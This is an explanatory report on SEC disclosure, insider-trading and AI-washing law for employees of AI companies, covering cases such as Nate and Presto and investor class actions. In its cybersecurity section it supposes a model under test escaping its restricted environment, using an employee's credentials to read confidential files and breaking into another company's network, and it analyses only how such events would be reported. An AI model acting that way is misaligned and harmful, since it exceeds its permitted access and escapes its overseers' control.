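### Annualised revenue, compute commitments and circular deals

AI companies often describe their sales with measures that don't appear in audited accounts. The most common is annualised revenue, or "run rate", which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Annual recurring revenue is similar but should count only revenue from subscriptions and other ongoing contracts. Neither measure has a single legal definition.

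At a fast-growing company, these measures can be far higher than the revenue it has earned. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). Those figures imply third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Multiplied by four, that gives annualised revenue of about $68 billion, while the company had earned about $33 billion in the first three quarters. Both numbers would be accurate, and a company may publish the larger one if it makes clear that it is annualised.

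The larger figure becomes misleading if the company calls it "revenue" or calculates it in a way investors wouldn't assume. For example, a start-up might count free trials as paying customers, annualise a month that included a large one-off payment, or change the definition between funding rounds without telling anyone. In 2020 the SEC told listed companies to define such measures, explain how they calculate them and disclose significant changes in method. Private companies have no equivalent checklist, but a half-truth about run rate can still be fraud.

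Stricter rules apply to adjusted profit figures. A listed company that publishes a profit measure outside standard accounting rules must also show the nearest standard measure and explain the difference. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* lists these "non-GAAP" measures among the main subjects of SEC staff's letters to companies. The staff consider it potentially misleading to leave out normal, recurring cash costs of running the business. An AI developer that trains a new model every few months would therefore take a risk by reporting a profit "excluding training costs", even if it labelled the figure clearly.

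The headline number in a large contract for computing power may not be a firm commitment. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, then warned investors in its next quarterly report that there was no assurance of a final agreement. Without such a warning, investors might mistake a tentative plan for a binding one. They could be misled in the same way if a developer announced $20 billion of computing capacity without disclosing a side letter that lets the supplier cancel. Procurement and legal staff would know about the letter. A listed developer must also tell investors about material cash it will need for contracts it has already signed.

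Some suppliers also fund their own customers. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's chips. This is lawful if the developer needs the chips, the shares are worth what the chip maker paid and both companies account for the deal properly. If the chip maker overpaid for the shares to win the order, part of its investment may really be a discount, which it should deduct from the revenue it reports.

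The SEC has brought cases over deals of this kind. In 2005 Time Warner paid $300 million to settle charges that included inflating online advertising revenue at its AOL division. The SEC alleged that AOL had given other companies the money to buy advertising they would not otherwise have bought. At an AI company, an engineer might notice that a customer has paid for a large cluster and barely uses it. Customers often buy capacity early, so low usage alone does not prove that the deal is a sham, but it is much stronger evidence alongside an email showing that the seller supplied the money.

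### Records, and warnings that never reach the people who write the filings

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a listed company to keep books and records that reflect its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. The company must also have internal accounting controls, such as a requirement that a second person approve large payments. A company can violate either duty without misleading an investor. For example, a manager at an AI developer might tell an engineer to tag the servers that answer customers' questions as "research". This would understate the cost of serving customers and overstate the product's profit. An engineer who complied could personally violate a separate SEC rule that forbids anyone to falsify these records.

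A listed company also needs disclosure controls, which are procedures for collecting the information its SEC reports must contain and getting it to senior managers in time to decide what to disclose. The officers who certify the reports must assess these controls. A newly listed company such as Anthropic gets extra time before management's first annual assessment of its financial controls, but it needs disclosure controls from its first periodic report.

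Suppose a researcher at a listed AI developer finds that its main product sometimes deletes customers' files, and that three of the largest customers are threatening to leave. Her manager closes the ticket. The next quarterly report says that the risks to the business have not materially changed. The finance chief, who approved that sentence, had never heard of the problem. A fraud case would probably fail because he lacked scienter (intent to deceive or recklessness). But the company may have breached the rule on disclosure controls if it had no reliable way for such a warning to reach him.

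The SEC used this rule against First American Financial, a title insurer. In May 2019 a journalist told the company that its website exposed more than 800 million document images, some containing Social Security numbers. First American issued a statement that evening. Its security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it within the time company policy required, but the executives responsible for the statement did not know this. The company paid just under $490,000 in 2021 to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In 2023 the SEC brought a broader case against the games company Activision Blizzard, which had no procedure for collecting and assessing complaints of workplace misconduct across its business units. Activision paid $35 million, which also covered a breach of Rule 21F-17.

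Both companies settled, so no court tested the SEC's theory in either case. The SEC had less success with it against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had compromised. SolarWinds had a system for rating security incidents and sending serious ones to senior managers, but staff rated two incidents too low. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the disclosure-controls claim, reasoning that errors can occur in a sound system. He also held that accounting controls do not include cybersecurity measures. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

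After that ruling, a single lost email is weak evidence. An employee has a stronger case if the safety team has no way to reach the people who prepare SEC reports, or if managers repeatedly tell staff not to escalate problems. Minutes, escalation policies and closed tickets can show either. The warning must also concern something that belongs in the company's filings, since these controls do not cover every internal disagreement about safety.

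In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. The new half-yearly form would still cover disclosure controls and include the officers' certifications, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*.

### Cybersecurity incidents and stolen model weights

Since December 2023, most listed companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events between regular reports. The company must file within four business days after it decides that the incident is material, not after it discovers the incident. If a developer's security team finds an intrusion on Monday, December 7, 2026, and executives decide on Thursday that it is material, the report is due on Wednesday, December 16.

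The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, and the SEC has said that deliberately postponing a committee meeting on the question could break this rule. The US Attorney General can allow a delay in publication if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Security engineers are well placed to show when the company understood what had happened. Useful evidence would include the incident timeline, or a message asking staff to stop assessing the damage until after an earnings call.

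An AI-related event counts as a cybersecurity incident under the SEC's definition only if it is an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems" that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. A registrant is, roughly, a company that files reports with the SEC. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities associations, quotes the definition in full.

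Theft of model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, easily fits this definition because someone without authority has copied confidential information from the company's systems. The company must still decide whether the theft is material. It probably is if the company earns most of its revenue from the stolen model, because a competitor or criminal could run the model without paying. The theft of an old model that the company was about to retire might not be material. The SEC expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitive position as well as immediate costs.

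An attack by the company's own model is harder to classify. If a model under test escapes its restricted environment and uses an employee's credentials to read confidential files, the event appears to fit the definition, which does not require a human attacker. The SEC has also said that an accidental occurrence can qualify. The company might reply that it had authorised the test, but this argument would be weak if it had not authorised the access.

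If the model instead breaks into another company's network and only that company's data is at risk, the developer would probably have no duty under Item 1.05. The attack may have been "conducted through" the developer's systems, but the definition also requires danger to the developer's own systems or information. The other company might have a duty under Item 1.05 if it is listed. The developer could still have to discuss the attack in its regular reports, for example if it faces a large lawsuit, and it must not make misleading statements about the attack. State laws on AI incidents have separate triggers and deadlines.

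Item 1.05 does not apply to OpenAI while it remains private. A listed company does not commit fraud under Rule 10b-5 merely by missing the filing deadline, because the SEC gave this item a limited safe harbour. The SEC can still enforce the filing duty.

The rule may not last. A resolution in Congress to overturn it was introduced in November 2023 but failed, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). In May 2025, banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. In January 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins's *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) announced a review of the wider body of disclosure rules that includes the definition.

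Item 1.05 was still in force in April 2026, when the associations repeated their request. SIFMA and its co-signatories argue that the SEC should not single out one type of risk, and that general rules already require companies to disclose material incidents. They would leave prompt announcements to Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which is optional. That would remove the fixed deadline, and missing that deadline is the simplest violation for an employee to identify. An employee considering a tip about a late report should therefore check that the current form still contains Item 1.05.

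### Insider trading on unreleased results

Insider trading usually means buying or selling a security on the basis of material information that is not public, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. The duty applies to ordinary employees as well as executives. A researcher at a listed AI developer would probably break the law if she saw that an unreleased model far outperformed its competitors and bought the company's shares before the announcement. A colleague who sold shares after learning, before the public did, that the model had failed would probably break it too. Passing the information to a friend who trades can also be illegal, even if the employee makes no money.

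Employees can commit insider trading even if nobody told them the secret explicitly. In 2017 Equifax, a credit-reporting company, asked Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, a software manager, to help build a website for people affected by a data breach. His managers told him it was for an unnamed client, but he worked out that the breach was Equifax's own. He bought options that would pay out if its shares fell, made more than $75,000 and later pleaded guilty to insider trading. An engineer at an AI company who is urgently asked to replace every access key could similarly infer that the company had been breached.

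Information about an AI model can also affect other companies' share prices. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to the cheap, capable models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An employee who knew of such a release in advance could have profited by betting against Nvidia. The SEC has pursued a comparable trade in the drug industry. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy his employer and within minutes bought options in Incyte, a similar company. A jury found him liable in 2024. Medivation's policy had barred staff from using confidential information to trade in other listed companies, which helped the SEC show that he had breached a duty. Davis Polk's *Your 2025 Form 10-K roadmap* describes how companies have since reconsidered their policies on such trades.

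Insider-trading law also covers employees of private AI companies. OpenAI's staff could break it by trading Microsoft's shares on inside information, or by selling OpenAI shares to a buyer who lacks the same information. Prediction-market bets on a model's release date usually come under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission rather than the SEC. The Commission has a similar antifraud rule and its own whistleblower awards.

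Public listings make share dealing a more pressing issue for ordinary staff. Dina reported that Anthropic let employees sell 10 percent of their shares on its first day of trading. Such sales are lawful unless the seller knows of a material problem that the company has not disclosed. A colleague who suspects illegal trading will rarely have brokerage records. The most helpful evidence for the SEC is the date on which the suspected trader learned the inside information, which it can compare with trading data. A meeting invitation or file-access log may show that date.

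### Buybacks and option grants

When a private AI company lets its staff sell shares, it often uses a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy shares from many holders on the same terms for a limited time. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Section 14(e) of the Exchange Act forbids misleading statements in any tender offer, including one for unlisted shares, and SEC rules require most offers to stay open for at least 20 business days. In the Ninth Circuit, negligence is enough to violate the ban on misleading statements, but several other appeals courts require scienter.

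Employees who sell in a tender offer are harmed if the company makes its prospects look worse than they are, which is the reverse of most securities fraud. Suppose a developer offers staff $40 a share and says it has "no current plans" to raise money when it is about to sign a deal with investors at $65 a share. An employee who sells 5,000 shares gives up $125,000. The finance and legal staff negotiating the deal would know the statement is false. The SEC alleged something similar in the Stiefel Laboratories case, although that concerned buybacks under an employee share plan.

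An employee who accepts stock options is taking on an investment, so the danger is that the company exaggerates. A recruiter might persuade an engineer to accept a lower salary in return for options by quoting annual recurring revenue of $200 million when the internal dashboard shows $60 million. Courts are more willing to treat a grant as a purchase of securities if the employee bargained for it, as this engineer did. If the company gives everyone the same options, it can argue that nobody bought them, which makes a fraud claim harder to bring.

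Private companies usually grant options under Rule 701, which exempts them from registering the shares. If a company sells more than $10 million of securities this way in twelve months, it must give recipients recent financial statements and a description of the risks. Option holders must receive these a reasonable time before they exercise. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, paid a $160,000 penalty in 2018 for granting about $13.8 million of options in a year without providing this information, when the threshold was $5 million. The SEC did not need to show that the company had lied to anyone. Employees can often spot this violation by checking whether they received financial statements before paying to exercise their options, but they may need help from someone in finance or legal to find out whether the company had crossed the threshold.

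## Government cases over exaggerated AI capabilities

Regulators use the term AI washing when a company claims to use AI it does not have or exaggerates how good its AI is. The SEC settled its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024. Since then, it and federal prosecutors have charged several more companies and founders under the same antifraud rules used in earlier technology cases. The law firm Quinn Emanuel compares the AI cases with those against Theranos, which ran most of its blood tests on modified commercial machines, and Nikola, whose promotional video showed a truck rolling downhill as if it were driving. Most of the AI companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so courts have tested very few of those findings.

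### Cases from 2024 and early 2025

Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, said it used its clients' data to help its AI "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". It had not used any client's data this way, and it admitted this when SEC examiners asked in July 2021, but it went on making similar claims. PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for 'AI Washing' Marketing Violations* dates the misleading statements from August 2019 to August 2023. Those made after the admission are the hardest to excuse, because the company could no longer say its marketing staff had misunderstood the engineers.

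Global Predictions, an adviser in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". It could not produce documents to support the first claim, and the SEC found that its technology did not include such forecasts. The SEC charged both firms under the Investment Advisers Act, which protects advisers' clients and which a firm can violate through negligence. The cases are therefore weaker precedents for AI developers, which do not usually give investment advice.

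In October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar, whose chief executive, Itai Liptz, had raised about $3.7 million from 45 investors. He told them that Rimar had an AI platform for trading shares and cryptocurrency, but the SEC found that it had none. Seward & Kissel (2024) note that the settlement also covered a board member. So a director who passes on an executive's false claim can also face charges.

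Kubient, an advertising company, sold a product called KAI that was supposed to detect adverts viewed by software rather than people. When Kubient went public in 2020, it told investors that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300 percent more fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, Kubient had not analysed any real data to support these claims. An engineer could have shown this by looking for a test of KAI's performance and finding none.

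Joonko was a recruitment start-up that said it used AI to find candidates from under-represented groups. Global Relay's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud* reports that the SEC and prosecutors charged its founder, Ilit Raz. The SEC alleged that she raised at least $21 million through false claims, including that Joonko had more than 100 customers. When an investor became suspicious, she allegedly sent forged contracts and falsified bank statements. The SEC called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". The key evidence was the genuine bank statements, which would have mattered just as much if Joonko had never mentioned AI.

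Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It was listed on Nasdaq until September 2024, according to lawyer Mayme Donohue's review of the SEC's approach to AI. Its January 2025 settlement is more relevant to AI developers than the others because Presto had a real product that restaurants used. The SEC found that every unit in commercial use until September 2022 ran on speech recognition that another company owned and operated, and that Presto did not disclose this. It also found that Presto then introduced its own version and claimed that this version eliminated human order-taking, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. A supplier contract would prove that the earlier technology was another company's, and order logs would show how often people helped. The SEC charged Presto with negligent misstatements and with lacking adequate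 disclosure controls.

### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to build a shopping app. A user would press one button to buy a pair of trainers from any online shop, and the app would choose the size, enter the address and card details and complete the purchase. Saniger told investors that AI did this work. In its complaint against him, the SEC (2025) quotes a pitch deck that described the app as "able to transact online without human intervention". He also told one venture capital fund that an average order took ten seconds.

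An employee of another fund tested the app by buying something, apparently without trouble, and then asked Saniger about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". On February 28, 2020, he replied that success ranged "from 93% to 97%", and that it was above 99 percent for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. Within five weeks, the two funds had invested $4 million each.

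In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors known as "purchasing assistants" completed the purchases from a call centre in the Philippines. Fortune's *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app* (2025) reports that workers in Romania also completed purchases.

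Nate did have some AI, which Saniger had bought from another company and hired data scientists to develop, but it never completed purchases consistently. In the autumn of 2021 he had his engineers build bots, simpler programs that could only handle websites they had been set up for. The bots were soon completing a significant share of orders. However, Saniger had told investors that Nate did not rely on bots, which, according to his pitch deck, "crash every time the merchant adds a new product". By late 2021 Nate's purchases were therefore partly automated, but the claim that AI was completing them was still false.

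#### What staff knew

The engineers who worked on automation knew the most. The SEC says their leaders told Saniger at various times that they had not yet built working AI, and that he instructed them not to discuss its status with other employees. Prosecutors say he also restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff the figure was a trade secret, so most employees could not see the number that contradicted the pitch. Calling it a trade secret would not have stopped anyone from giving it to the SEC. Employees in other departments had clues too, because some managed the call centre and some paid hundreds of contractors to do work that the app supposedly did by itself.

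Saniger also allegedly used engineers to stage the demonstrations, keeping them on standby to complete test purchases manually while investors tried the app. He gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could process those people's later orders quickly. This evidence helps the government because it suggests he knew what investors would see if they were treated like ordinary users.

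In a Slack message on June 11, 2021, an automation employee confirmed to Saniger that the app's automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a second funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors. The message cannot prove what he knew on May 19, when he allegedly told another investor that AI powered the app. To prove that, the government needs the engineers' earlier updates. An employee in their position should record the date of each update, because a warning is evidence only about statements made after it.

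#### Saniger's possible defence and the state of the case

Saniger's lawyers could argue from the wording of the 93 to 97 percent claim that he was estimating how the technology would perform under certain conditions. He told the fund to look at "the automation piece only" and to assume that Nate's users represented the whole world. But the investor had asked about the failure rate "today" and about when a human had to step in. The pitch decks and staged demonstrations gave the same impression without those conditions.

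In June 2022 the technology news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The indictment alleges that Saniger continued to tell investors that people were needed only for a few tasks and for "edge cases". Nate failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything they had put in.

Prosecutors and the SEC charged Saniger in April 2025. The criminal case has one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Saniger waived extradition from Spain, pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond. Quinn Emanuel reported in mid-2026 that his pretrial motions were due in September and that the court had scheduled a conference for November 5. The SEC's civil case has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain, and the first conference in that case was set for June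 26. A verdict in either case would be the first real courtroom test of the government's approach to AI claims.

If an employee waits too long to report, the SEC can run out of time to seek a civil penalty, which it generally must do within five years. In the civil case, Saniger agreed to pause that period for two weeks in February 2025, and the SEC sued on April 9. Five years and two weeks before that was March 26, 2020, one day before the first fund invested. If the SEC had sued a month later, it might have been unable to seek penalties over the first funding round.

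### Cases from 2026, and scams that only use the word

In August 2026 the SEC settled with GenesisAI, which planned an online marketplace for AI products, and its founder, Archil Cheishvili. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), they raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. They projected annual revenue of as much as $250 million by 2024 and valued the company at more than $200 million. The marketplace was in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable. The valuations were Cheishvili's subjective estimates, and the claimed waiting list of customers did not exist. The SEC (2026) explains in its complaint that the claimed partnerships were non-binding memoranda of understanding.

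In the GenesisAI case, the SEC alleged only negligence, under Section 17(a)(2). It argued that the founder should have known the projections had no reasonable basis. The case is therefore useful to employees who see a wildly optimistic forecast but cannot prove that anyone lied. A product roadmap showing that the marketplace was still in testing would help prove negligence, even without an email revealing a lie.

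In the other large case of 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed a ten-count indictment in April against the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, which marketed itself as an AI-driven education company. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged misconduct as conventional accounting and securities fraud. Like AllHere and Joonko, the case belongs with the false revenue cases, although lawyers often list all three under AI washing.

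Some defendants had no real business. The SEC has sued a Texas man named Fuller over $12.3 million that he raised for supposed AI trading in cryptocurrency. InvestmentNews' *SEC sues Texas man over alleged $12.3 million AI crypto scheme* reports that he allegedly spent about 3 percent of the money on cryptocurrency and invented an insurance company to reassure investors. In February 2026 a judge sentenced the man behind PGI Global, another investment scheme that advertised AI trading, to 20 years in prison. Nisli (2026) discusses that case alongside Nate, but Nate had a real business, with engineers, an app and customers who received their trainers. In a scheme like Fuller's, the claim of AI trading serves to reassure investors, like the invented insurance company.

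These cases differ in whether the fraud depended on the claims about AI. Fuller's case would still be fraud without them, and Joonko's largely would be too. The fraud in Nate's and Presto's cases did depend on them, because investors were paying for software that would replace human labour. An employee should therefore look for bank records and contracts in the first kind of case, and system logs and supplier agreements in the second.

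The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has brought similar cases over what companies tell their customers. In 2024, DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025, Workado settled a case over its detector of AI-written text, which it had called 98 percent accurate but which scored 53 percent in independent testing. The FTC does not pay whistleblowers but the SEC can, so an employee who knows that the company made the same claim to investors has a reason to tell the SEC too.

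### What SEC leaders have said about AI disclosures

The SEC created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit in February 2025, whose responsibilities include AI-related fraud. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* notes that the agency singled out the Nate case in that year's results. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, has promised to go "back to basics", which he describes as protecting investors and safeguarding markets.

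Woodcock made his clearest statement on AI companies in a Reuters interview on October 30, 2026. Prentice (2026) reported in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* that the SEC was examining these companies' disclosures as investors worried about a possible AI bubble and circular deals. Woodcock said that the SEC did not want to stand in the way of innovation, but that if companies fail to disclose material information, "then enforcement will be present". He did not name a company or announce an investigation. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* summarises his two main concerns as people who use AI to deceive social media users and companies that do not properly disclose their own use of AI.

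Other parts of the SEC also review AI claims. Its examiners planned to check the accuracy of these claims in the 2026 fiscal year, but they inspect investment advisers, brokers and similar firms, not normally AI developers. The staff who review listed companies' filings are more relevant to developers. Donohue describes letters from these staff asking companies how they had developed and validated their AI, how far they depended on other suppliers, and what the AI did in practice. The SEC eventually publishes these letters and the companies' replies. A reply can be a good document for an employee to check, because it answers a specific question and the company's lawyers will have thought about the wording.

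### Why the cases say little about AI that works

The table shows how the cases over AI claims have turned out. It leaves out iLearningEngines and the investment scams.

| Case | Main charge | Outcome or latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Misleading statements by an investment adviser | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (2024) | Misleading statements by an investment adviser | $175,000 penalty |
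| Joonko's founder (2024) | Civil and criminal fraud | Charged in June 2024 |
| Kubient's chief executive (2024) | Civil and criminal fraud | Guilty plea; a year and a day in prison |
| Rimar (2024) | Fraud on investors and advisory clients | $310,000 in penalties; Liptz also repaid about $214,000 |
| Presto (2025) | Negligent misstatements; poor disclosure controls | Order to stop; no penalty, partly because of its finances |
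| Nate's founder (2025) | Civil and criminal fraud | Not guilty plea |
| GenesisAI (2026) | Negligent misstatements | Founder agreed to pay about $109,000, subject to court approval |

These were small companies, and several had failed by the time the government acted. Most of the claims could also be checked with a yes-or-no question, such as whether Delphia used its clients' data or whether Presto owned its speech recognition. Even Nate's figure of 93 percent can be checked without a precise definition of automation, because it is clearly wrong if the true figure is about zero.

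A leading AI developer is more likely to overstate how well a working product performs. Suppose it tells investors that its coding agent "fixes 80 percent of software faults on its own", when the agent scores 80 percent on the company's internal benchmark but only 50 percent on customers' code, where the faults are messier. The company could reply that the figure is accurate for the benchmark. To prove the figure misleading, the SEC would have to show that investors took it to describe results for customers. It would also have to settle what counts as a fix, a measurement problem that did not arise in the Nate case.

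Investors who tried Nate's app could not see the workers in the Philippines, whereas anyone can pay for a month of the coding agent and try it. That would help the company argue that the market already knew the agent's limits. But outsiders cannot easily see how the agent performs across thousands of customers, and a company that has that information can mislead people by publishing only the benchmark.

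None of these cases shows that such a description would be lawful, and the rule on half-truths could well cover the 80 percent claim. But the government has not yet used an AI case to establish when selective measurement becomes unlawful, and Presto, the closest example, settled without a court ruling. An employee at a developer with a working product should therefore look for a definite claim within the favourable description. Claims such as "without human review", "trained entirely on licensed data" and "in daily use at 200 hospitals" can be checked in much the same way as those at Nate and Presto.

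### Does the SEC pursue only easy targets?

Critics could argue from the table that the SEC punishes small companies for crude lies while the largest developers, whose claims move far more money, face no action. The agency's overall record gives them some support. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that enforcement actions fell 40 percent, from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 348 in 2026. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* cites research showing that the SEC collected only $800 million from public companies in fiscal 2025, the lowest since at least 2017. According to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), Woodcock has said that the Commission has "deliberately shifted" its approach.

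There is a reasonable case for starting with small companies, though, because their investors often have nobody else to protect them. Analysts, short sellers and journalists study a listed developer's claims, and its shareholders can bring class actions. The people who invested an average of $1,300 in GenesisAI were unlikely to hire their own lawyers. Investors in small companies can also lose everything, as Nate's did, whereas shareholders in a large developer that exaggerated one product might lose a few percent.

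Bringing clear cases also makes sensible use of limited staff. A weak case against a well-funded company can take years and end in a ruling that makes later cases harder, as the SEC found with SolarWinds. If a jury convicts Saniger of securities fraud for claiming a false automation rate, prosecutors could cite the verdict in a case against a much larger company.

The lack of cases against leading developers may also reflect how long investigations take. The SEC charged Saniger more than five years after his email about the 93 to 97 percent success rate, and nearly three years after the press first questioned that rate. If a large developer misled investors in 2025, a case might not become public before the end of the decade. Anthropic has been listed for less than three weeks.

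These arguments explain the record so far, but they would explain the same record less well in 2030. By then the SEC will have had time to act on the disclosures that Woodcock says it is examining now, and Anthropic will have filed several annual reports. If the agency is still bringing only cases like GenesisAI, the critics will have a much stronger point. For now, the absence of cases against large developers is not a sign that the SEC would ignore a tip from an employee of one.

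## Investor lawsuits over AI claims, product safety and security

Shareholders have sued many of the larger companies that the SEC has not charged. In a securities class action, a few investors sue, usually after the share price has fallen, on behalf of everyone who bought shares during a certain period. Most court rulings on statements about AI and product safety come from these suits, and the rulings show how judges treat information from employees.

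### The number of suits and how they end

*Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, by Shah, Riper and Nasta of the consultancy Secretariat, counts 51 suits filed from 2020 through 2025 in which investors sued under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11 and made at least one of three kinds of AI-related allegation. In 33 suits, investors alleged AI washing. In 18, they alleged that the company had hidden risks or limitations of its AI. In six, they alleged that an algorithm had failed and damaged the business. One example is Upstart's lending model, which allegedly mispriced loans when interest rates rose. Some suits fall into more than one group.

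Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) gives a slightly higher total of 57 for the same six years. Shah and colleagues had removed several cases with no allegations specifically about AI, including one against SoundHound AI. The table combines the higher yearly counts with outcomes calculated from the percentages in Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*.

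| Year filed | AI-related suits | Dismissed by end of 2025 | Settled | Still open | Share of other suits dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 (38%) | 4 | 1 | 56% |
| 2022 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 2 | 2 | 51% |
| 2023 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 1 | 2 | 46% |
| 2024 | 15 | 5 (33%) | 1 | 9 | 36% |
| 2025 | 16 | – | – | – | – |
| First half of 2026 | 15 | – | – | – | – |

AI suits from 2021 and 2022 did better than other securities suits, but there were only 14 of them, and AI suits from 2023 did worse.

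A filing is an allegation, and it shows only that investors lost money and that a law firm saw a possible claim. The sums in the headlines also need caution. Two of the AI suits from the first half of 2026 account for about $1.2 trillion of what Cornerstone Research calls maximum dollar loss, which is the fall in a company's market value from its peak during the period in dispute to the day after that period ends, whatever caused the fall.

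Settlements do not prove fraud either, because companies usually settle without admitting wrongdoing. Among the main kinds of federal securities class action filed since 1997, 46 percent of suits settled and 45 percent were dismissed. Only 22 suits, or 0.4 percent, reached trial.

Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of nine major rulings on AI suits between 2023 and mid-2025. The judge dismissed at least part of the case in all nine, but this did not necessarily end the suits, because a suit continues if even one claim survives. For securities suits in general, Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports that judges denied 38 percent of motions to dismiss at least in part. That figure counts mixed rulings as successes for investors, whereas the analysis of nine rulings counts them as defeats.

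The eight AI suits that had settled by January 2026 had a median settlement of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities suits generally. The settlements ranged from $1.3 million, paid by the consumer-products company Aterian, to $189 million, paid by the self-driving truck company TuSimple. According to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026), the median time from filing to settlement was 3.7 years in the first half of 2026.

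Anthropic's listing in November exposed it to Section 11 suits over its registration statement. Among investor suits over initial public offerings between 2010 and 2024, the median time from offering to suit was 306 days. The same interval would put a suit against Anthropic in September 2027, though many newly listed companies never face one.

### What investors must show before they can demand documents

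In most American civil cases, a plaintiff who makes a plausible accusation can soon demand the other side's emails. Investors in a securities class action usually have to wait until a judge decides that their complaint meets the stricter standard of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The Act requires, among other things, that the complaint support a "strong inference" of scienter. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

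Investors therefore need inside information before they have any right to obtain it. Their lawyers hire investigators to interview former employees. The complaint quotes these employees as "confidential witnesses", identified only by a number, a job and dates of employment. Judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, expect the complaint to show that each witness was in a position to know the facts and that the witness's account bears on what the person who made the challenged statement knew.

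These accounts can also prove unreliable. In a suit against Boeing over its 787 airliner, investors relied on an engineer who supposedly had first-hand knowledge of failed stress tests. An investigator had spoken to him, but the investors' lawyers had not. When Boeing's lawyers questioned him, he denied most of what the complaint attributed to him. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal and told the trial judge to consider penalties for the investors' lawyers.

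Talking to investors' lawyers does not count as reporting to the SEC, so it cannot earn an employee a whistleblower award. It may also breach the employee's confidentiality agreement, even though that agreement could not lawfully stop the employee from contacting the SEC.

### Nvidia and the contents of unseen reports

Witnesses often know that a report existed but cannot describe its contents, which was the main problem in a suit against Nvidia. The company sold its GeForce chips for video games, but in 2017 and 2018 many buyers used them to mine cryptocurrency. Investors alleged that Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, understated how much of its revenue depended on miners. Demand fell along with cryptocurrency prices, and in November 2018 Nvidia's shares lost more than a quarter of their value in two trading days.

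Former employees said that Nvidia tracked who bought its chips and that Huang had access to the data. The complaint did not quote an internal report showing miners' total share of sales. Instead, the investors hired a consultancy, which used public information about mining to estimate that Nvidia had earned about $1.1 billion more from miners than it disclosed. The investors argued that Huang's internal reports must have shown a sum that large.

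A divided Ninth Circuit panel let the case continue in 2023. The dissenting judge objected that the investors were relying mainly on an outside expert to show that the statements were false. Nvidia appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that investors could defeat the purpose of the 1995 Act by paying an expert to guess what a company's documents contained. The investors replied that they had more than one expert's opinion, because a bank's analysts had independently reached a similar estimate and Nvidia's sales had dropped when mining collapsed.

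The Court heard the case in November 2024 but dismissed it a month later without deciding it, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place. Investors are still testing how much weight judges will give expert opinions at this stage, according to Skadden's *AI-Related Claims and Other Securities Litigation Trends to Watch*.

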